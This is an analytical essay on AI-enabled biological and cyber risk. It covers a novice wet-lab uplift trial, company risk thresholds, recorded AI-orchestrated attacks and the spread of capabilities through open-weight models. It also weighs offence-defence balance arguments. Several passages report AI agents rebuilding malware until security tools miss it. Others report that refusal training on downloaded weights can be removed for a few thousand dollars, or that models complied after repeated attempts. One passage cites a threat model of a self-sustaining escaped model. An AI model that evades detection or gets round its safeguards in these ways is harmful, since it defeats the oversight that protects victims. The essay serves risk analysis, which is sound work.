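Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in that is simpler than influenza, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

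The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

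| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, rate that surveyed forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual rate | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The AI group did best at growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner than the internet group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

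After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly, had no effect or helped them substantially, but it probably did not triple their chance of success.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show careful hand movements and what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came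 to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the null result can and cannot settle

Hong and colleagues' null result may mean that AI had no effect or that their trial was too small to detect one. So few novices finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

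The trial is much better evidence against the large effect that many people expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. At the predicted 27 percent chance of finishing, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. METR's writer says the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The low completion rate in the internet group is also reassuring, because it suggests the work is harder for beginners than experts had believed, whatever tools they use.

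This reassurance can't be assumed to hold for the models of December 2026. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was still running. Better models should make fewer errors in DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues say that newer biology-specific systems already do. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Stronger models may help less with clumsiness at the bench. Uplift for novices has probably risen since mid-2025, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

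Newer trials have not filled the gap. The AI developer Reflection ran a study shortly before releasing its model Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the sample was small, with one significant outlier, and no one carried out a plan in a laboratory. The study also compared the two models with each other, so it is weak evidence about how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

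*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that novices may be the wrong people to study, because people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI. They can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer. METR's writer wants trials of expert teams too, but warns that these would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and researchers cannot easily score an attempt to do something new. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, whereas a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

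### The companies' risk thresholds

Companies therefore rely largely on quicker tests to decide how to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than measured uplift, but it may be the best a company can do before a release.

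Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns novel ones. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's public evidence, says a model reaches CB-2 when it could replace the extremely specialized expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

Throughout 2026 Anthropic placed its strongest models between these thresholds. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave the same classification to Claude Opus 5 in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for that model, and to Mythos 5.1 in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In another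 system card that September, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold.

In November Anthropic judged that its new Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision points to another weakness, Anthropic's heavy dependence on tests that people have to run. The most recent automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with people may be more realistic, but they are slow, and outsiders would have trouble repeating them.

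The thresholds affect what the public can use. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. An ordinary user may therefore get much less uplift than the model's test scores suggest, as long as the safeguards hold.

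### Mirror bacteria

CB-2 is a separate threshold partly because a new kind of weapon might do damage that no existing one could. Biologists have identified one organism that might be that dangerous, the *mirror bacterium*, although nobody has made one. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

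*Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), by Adamala and 37 other scientists, warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, which depend on recognizing molecules by their shape. Natural predators might not control the bacteria either. The paper recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating mirror life before they changed their minds.

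They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Mirror bacteria are therefore not a recipe for ruin in Nielsen's sense, because making them would be neither simple nor cheap. For now the danger looks more like Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, in which well-meaning scientists go ahead without understanding the risk. AI could shorten the decade and later reduce the expertise the work demands. Neither has happened yet, but the example weakens the assumption that the worst possible biological disaster would resemble a natural pandemic.

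### Cyber: when the model does the work

In computer security, an AI agent can do the work itself, without physical labor or special materials, so test results are a better guide to what an attacker could do than they are in biology.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

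Halving the strength of a key does far more than halve the attacker's work. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps in an attack. A system with 128 bits of strength would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, which is out of reach for any computer. With 64 bits it would take about 2⁶⁴, which a large computing project could manage. (These figures illustrate the principle and are not HAWK's own.)

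The result shows extraordinary capability, but the uplift is harder to judge. A researcher guided the model, but two years of specialist review had not produced the same attack. No harm was recorded. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The discovery kept a weak standard out of use. However, a state or a large criminal group could easily have afforded the same $100,000 and would have had reason to keep the attack secret.

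### Recorded misuse

Attackers already use AI routinely in computer crime and espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In most of these cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

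In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Whenever a security product detected the operators' malware, their AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer did. Spies used to face more work each time defenders learned to detect a tool, and Anthropic argues that this kind of automation shifts the burden back to the defenders.

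Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting credentials for more than 40 corporate networks over about 34 hours.

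Anthropic's investigations support the claim that AI increases the number of capable attackers. The company found that a lone activist and several unconnected criminals had each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The news site CyberScoop's account of the same investigations mentions a workshop for software exploits run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign that a government is behind an attack.

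AI has also helped with fraud on a scale that would otherwise take a large staff. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. The results were less impressive when the software had to work in a physical weapon. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

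Anthropic's five biological cases are more ambiguous. They involve working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, who got around the company's regional restrictions to use Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. In one case, safeguards blocked the most dangerous requests on the stronger models, and the researcher got only limited help from weaker ones. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm or take the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent, and it reports no attack or finished weapon. In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

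All of this evidence is selective, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only what people do with its own models. The true amount of misuse is certainly larger. But the total stolen by AI-assisted criminals would overstate what AI contributed, because some of these break-ins would have happened anyway. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large thefts. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals without AI. The laboratory trial has a comparison group, but its participants were not real attackers.

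### Materials, hands and motives

Sceptics accept most of these findings about capability but deny that they amount to a threat of mass death. They argue that a lack of information was rarely the only thing stopping would-be attackers, who also need materials, hands-on skill and a firm intention to kill.

The laboratory trial is stronger evidence for them than its headline numbers alone. Almost all the novices failed, even though Hong and colleagues gave everyone a working laboratory and a stocked inventory and divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to find the equipment, buy supplies without attracting attention and put all the steps together.

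When an attack requires several steps and AI helps with only one, the others still limit the chance of success. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attack requires a sound plan, the right materials, successful laboratory work and an effective release, and that an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is one in 10,000. An AI that raises the chance of a sound plan to 90 percent makes success nine times as likely, but the attacker still fails 9,991 times out of 10,000. Even a guaranteed sound plan would raise the chance of success only to one in 1,000.

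The same calculation should also worry the sceptics. If thousands of people try, a ninefold increase in each person's chance means nine times as many expected successes. Gains at different stages multiply, so if AI also raised the chance of successful laboratory work from 10 to 50 percent, the overall chance would be 45 times its original level. This is why it matters so much whether better models can teach practical skill, and why a 2025 study that found a null result needs repeating.

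The argument from bottlenecks is also much weaker for governments and their laboratories, which already have materials and trained staff. The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in explaining Fable 5's restrictions, notes that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A shortage of specialist expertise may be their main constraint, and AI may be able to supply that expertise. But there are few such states and, like the nuclear powers, they have a lot to lose. AI that helps them makes the world more dangerous, but it doesn't create the large number of attackers that the many-actors calculation depends on.

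The number of capable cyberattackers is already growing, and the sceptics' best remaining argument concerns motive. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, activists, thrill seekers and insiders. Criminals usually want money, and a gang that extorts hospitals and retailers needs them to stay in operation long enough to pay. Terrorists want destruction, but Lohn says their technical ability has historically been low. He also notes that many researchers consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible, and that these attacks have played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

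But AI can make up for low ability, so the terrorists' poor record is not a safe guide to what they will do next. Lohn himself points out that a cyberattack could in principle cause a disaster in almost any other field, since so much physical infrastructure depends on computers. In the 2026 cases, many more people broke into many more systems, mostly to steal. This is good evidence that the number of capable attackers is rising, but none of the attacks came close to the scale of Bostrom's threshold.

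## How dangerous capabilities spread

Anthropic could investigate the break-ins described above and close the attackers' accounts because they were using models on its own servers. It can't do this when attackers use a model that somebody else has trained, copied or downloaded. The number of capable attackers therefore depends on how quickly an ability spreads beyond the few laboratories that first develop it. Abilities spread as chips get cheaper, training gets more efficient, and researchers publish their methods. Spies can also steal a model's weights, or the developer can give them away. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*.

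### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as training becomes cheaper. A developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, which they write as f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Performance is therefore

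p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, so those who spend the most can reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose the cost of training a model with a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, it would have fallen by a factor of 81, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million. A developer still spending $100 million could then train a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. If the number of organizations that can afford a sum is inversely proportional to the sum (an invented but reasonable rule), 81 times as many could train the original model, which would multiply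 n, the number of capable actors, by 81.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, and a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. The large investor reaches it first, followed by the company and then the individual. By then, the large investor has gained other abilities that the others lack. Regulators who want to find new dangers early can therefore watch a handful of big developers, at least for a while.

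Leading developers can even pull further ahead as old capabilities spread, because they also spend more each year and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. It published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. A widening lead offers little protection by itself, since an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. The lead also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little room for improvement. If planning some kind of attack had a similar ceiling, followers would eventually be as good at it as the leaders.

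### How fast costs are falling

The assumed threefold rate is close to what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Part of that drop came from competition between sellers. For the rest, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the figures from Gundlach et al., which are yearly factors of about 1.3 from hardware and 3.22 from algorithms (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75).

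These figures describe the cost of running models. For training, the same paper cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The table applies each rate to the $100 million model and includes the factor of 1.3 for hardware in every row but the first.

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after four years |
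|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 3× | $1.2 million |
| Training estimate | 3.5× | $670,000 |
| Running-cost estimate, low end | 2.0× | $6.2 million |
| Running-cost estimate, middle | 4.2× | $330,000 |
| Running-cost estimate, high end | 8.8× | $17,000 |

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large after four years, and some estimates lie well outside this range. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a survey of the evidence, puts gains in mathematics and coding above tenfold a year, which matters for cyberattacks. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures how fast the lowest cost of reaching each level of capability falls. At 60-fold a year, the $100 million model would cost about $8 after four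 years, so the rate is very unlikely to last that long. The estimate probably also includes gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so needs less compute.

Newcomers may gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to a type of network called the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so someone who trains a small model misses much of the benefit. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, adds that better data, rather than cleverer algorithms, may explain most of the gains, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate of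 those gains almost tenfold.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Few attackers would wait years for training to become affordable when they can download a model that somebody else has paid for. The more important delay is therefore how long open-weight models take to match today's best closed models. Epoch AI measures this delay, as do two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 the same month, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers its earlier test of DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its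 own estimates.

| Source and date | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Digital Watch on CAISI, May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
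| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months in cyber through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's general estimates of the gap rose slightly. The gap also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber exercises but nearly seven on a simulated attack against a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, sees this as a sign that open models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones.

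Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave this view some support in July. It beat leading American models in a test of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and found it far behind the newest models at cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the weakness to distillation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and copying another model's answers may transfer common skills better than rare, difficult ones.

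The reassurance lasted about a month, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) placed it close to the best American models. Researchers at Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

A six-month delay is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind and said the months are now "denser". If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results imply, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leading models can. These comparisons mostly use closed models that companies have already released or announced. The companies' strongest internal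 models are further ahead, so the delay from first discovery to free download is longer than the table shows.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models are already widely used. They account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Long Yue of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, who cites the platform's spring 2026 report. In one week of August, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, recorded 34.25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Global Times is Chinese state media, and OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ratio is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

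In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They concluded that American businesses choose Chinese AI models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that it would take six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor guide to how widely companies use the models.

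The chairmen compare the trend with the spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but think AI will be harder to remove. A radio on a mobile phone mast has a physical location, but a company can adapt an AI model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

Much of the chairmen's concern is about economic dependence on China, which is separate from the fragile-world argument. A customer-service assistant at Airbnb, for example, doesn't help anyone attack a power grid. But the chairmen also address the spread of dangerous capabilities directly. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest financial institutions within a few days in September and October. According to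 public reports, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The claim that China is no longer safely six months behind in cyber capabilities rests largely on a report by an American developer that competes with Z.ai, the company it was assessing. According to the report, Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's independent estimate of six to seven months suggests that the gap is short but has not disappeared.

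### Why safeguards on downloaded models do not last

Once somebody runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer's monitoring and bans no longer apply. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The refusals are encoded in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken them with further training. Removing this safeguard costs much less than building the model because the model already has the dangerous knowledge and doesn't have to be taught it. The House chairmen put the cost of removal at a few thousand dollars of compute for Z.ai's model.

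Safeguards on downloadable models were still weak in 2026, and testers often didn't need to remove them. AISI reported that the safeguards had largely failed to hinder its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. Baptista and Chen quote an AI governance researcher in Beijing who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. The protections included training the model to refuse harmful requests, as well as systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai can apply all of them on its own servers, but only the training goes out with the weights.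 A developer could also try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by leaving relevant material out of its training. This is difficult in cybersecurity because finding flaws in software is also part of writing good software.

Cost doesn't offer much protection either. At advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Lack of skill still limits what many criminals do with these tools. In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, a researcher told Axios that many real-world AI-written attacks were not very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

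### Barnett's closing window

If dangerous capabilities keep spreading, governments may eventually be unable to stop them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper published in June, examines which developments would leave governments in that position. It starts from a possible agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check each other's compliance.

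The plan focuses on training because even a frontier model can run on a few chips, so its use is much harder to detect than its training. Barnett sorts the developments that could defeat the plan into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new chip production becomes untraceable | Owners learn to defeat monitoring |
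| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from more compute per answer | Training across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model escapes that can keep itself running | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; AI development spreads to more countries, or great powers fight | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

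Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so governments have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, limits on compute would probably be useless. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware performed as well as the best models from a year or less earlier. Training such a model on consumer hardware, however, remains far out of reach.

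Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it may not restore the earlier situation. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different chips, and a developer might secretly keep one. Even a government that had deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival.

Barnett argues that governments may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. Nor can anyone reliably measure whether a system could drive the development of a dangerous successor by itself. Barnett therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear, in five ways:

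- Track existing AI chips, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy chips.
- Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places.
- Develop monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use.
- Require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns.
- Begin diplomacy, above all between the United States and China.

These steps would not stop AI development, and Barnett thinks they would be a relatively small burden now. The case for them is strongest for hardware, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and large data centres hold most of the computing power. A government can still use that concentration but would struggle to recreate it later.

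The argument from an invisible threshold is harder to assess. It would support acting early at almost any date, and it is also consistent with our having already crossed the threshold. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model makes this possibility more serious, because it includes any model that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, or could be modified to do so. The plan lets people keep using today's models on the assumption that none qualifies, but anyone who thinks these models already help substantially with AI research has reason to doubt that.

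### The leaders' head start

The more hopeful view is that capabilities will spread, but the order in which people get them can help defenders. If the largest developers reach a dangerous ability first, they can warn others and give defenders access before attackers have it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time". By the House chairmen's dates, organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had about five months before a comparable open model appeared.

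Open models also help defenders who have no such access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

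A lead helps only if developers know what their models can do, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a dangerous ability until the model is already widely available. They also doubt that a lead would be enough in biotechnology, where a very capable model might fail to find a cure for something that a weaker model had helped to design. They want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of abilities that favour attackers this heavily, which is close to Barnett's position.

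## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

A few months' warning helps defenders only if they can use it to put protections in place before attackers catch up. That depends largely on the offence-defence balance, an idea that political scientists first applied to wars over land. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of tanks to overcome $1 million of fortifications, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defender, whereas a balance of 1:2 would favour the attacker.

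Armies have long used the rule of thumb that an invader needs three troops for every defender. Lohn found no consensus on which side has the advantage in cyberspace, although many people believe attackers do, and collected nine arguments for each side. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can set up several barriers against intruders. Attackers choose the target and the moment, may need only one success, and face defenders who must keep their systems running while protecting them. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and thinks the field is too varied for a single answer.

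The ratio also depends on the attacker's goal. With the same tools, a criminal may rob one careless company easily but find it too hard to shut down a country's banks. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They still think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

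### When both sides spend more

AI makes skilled work cheaper for both attackers and defenders, which is rather like raising both sides' budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled the effect of such increases on ground invasions and attacks on software in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. In their models, as both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

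Half a border wall gives little protection because the attacker can walk around the end. Doubling the spending completes the wall and much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

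In their invasion model, suppose an attack could come at any of ten points, each point has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, and 0.8 of it gets through. With two units on each side, 1.2 units get through, with four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do.

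The Allies faced the first part of this problem in Normandy in 1944. They misled the Germans about where they would land, which forced the defenders to spread out. Some beaches were already congested, so the Allies could not have made full use of many more troops. A much larger German army, however, could have defended every plausible landing site.

In software, the equivalent of a gap in the wall is a *zero-day*, a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If the attacker finds A of a system's N flaws and the defender independently finds D, the attacker will have, on average, A × (N − D)/N zero-days. The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

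| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws, and after that the defender benefits. But if a single flaw is enough for a disastrous break-in, the defender has to find nearly all the flaws. If each side has found 99 of 100 flaws, there is still a 99 percent chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed. An attacker who has found only ten flaws has a 10 percent chance of knowing it. If ten such attackers work separately, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them does.

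The model leaves out several things. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it. The attacks on Firefox described earlier exploited that delay.

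Missile defence may never reach the stage at which more spending by both sides helps the defender. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping it, and half the missiles that get past hit the ship. Ten missiles then produce 0.45 hits on average and 100 missiles produce 4.5, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. The ship can't saturate the air with interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders might eventually saturate the air around a target with them, though both researchers are far from certain. They left pathogens for later research.

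### Six centuries of evidence

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies that looked just as disruptive did not. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. People then would probably have expected disaster if they had known how much computing power terrorists and lone psychopaths would one day carry in their pockets. Yet viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large share of the online economy. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy as a whole, but Tabarrok finds this about what one would expect as more of the economy moved online.

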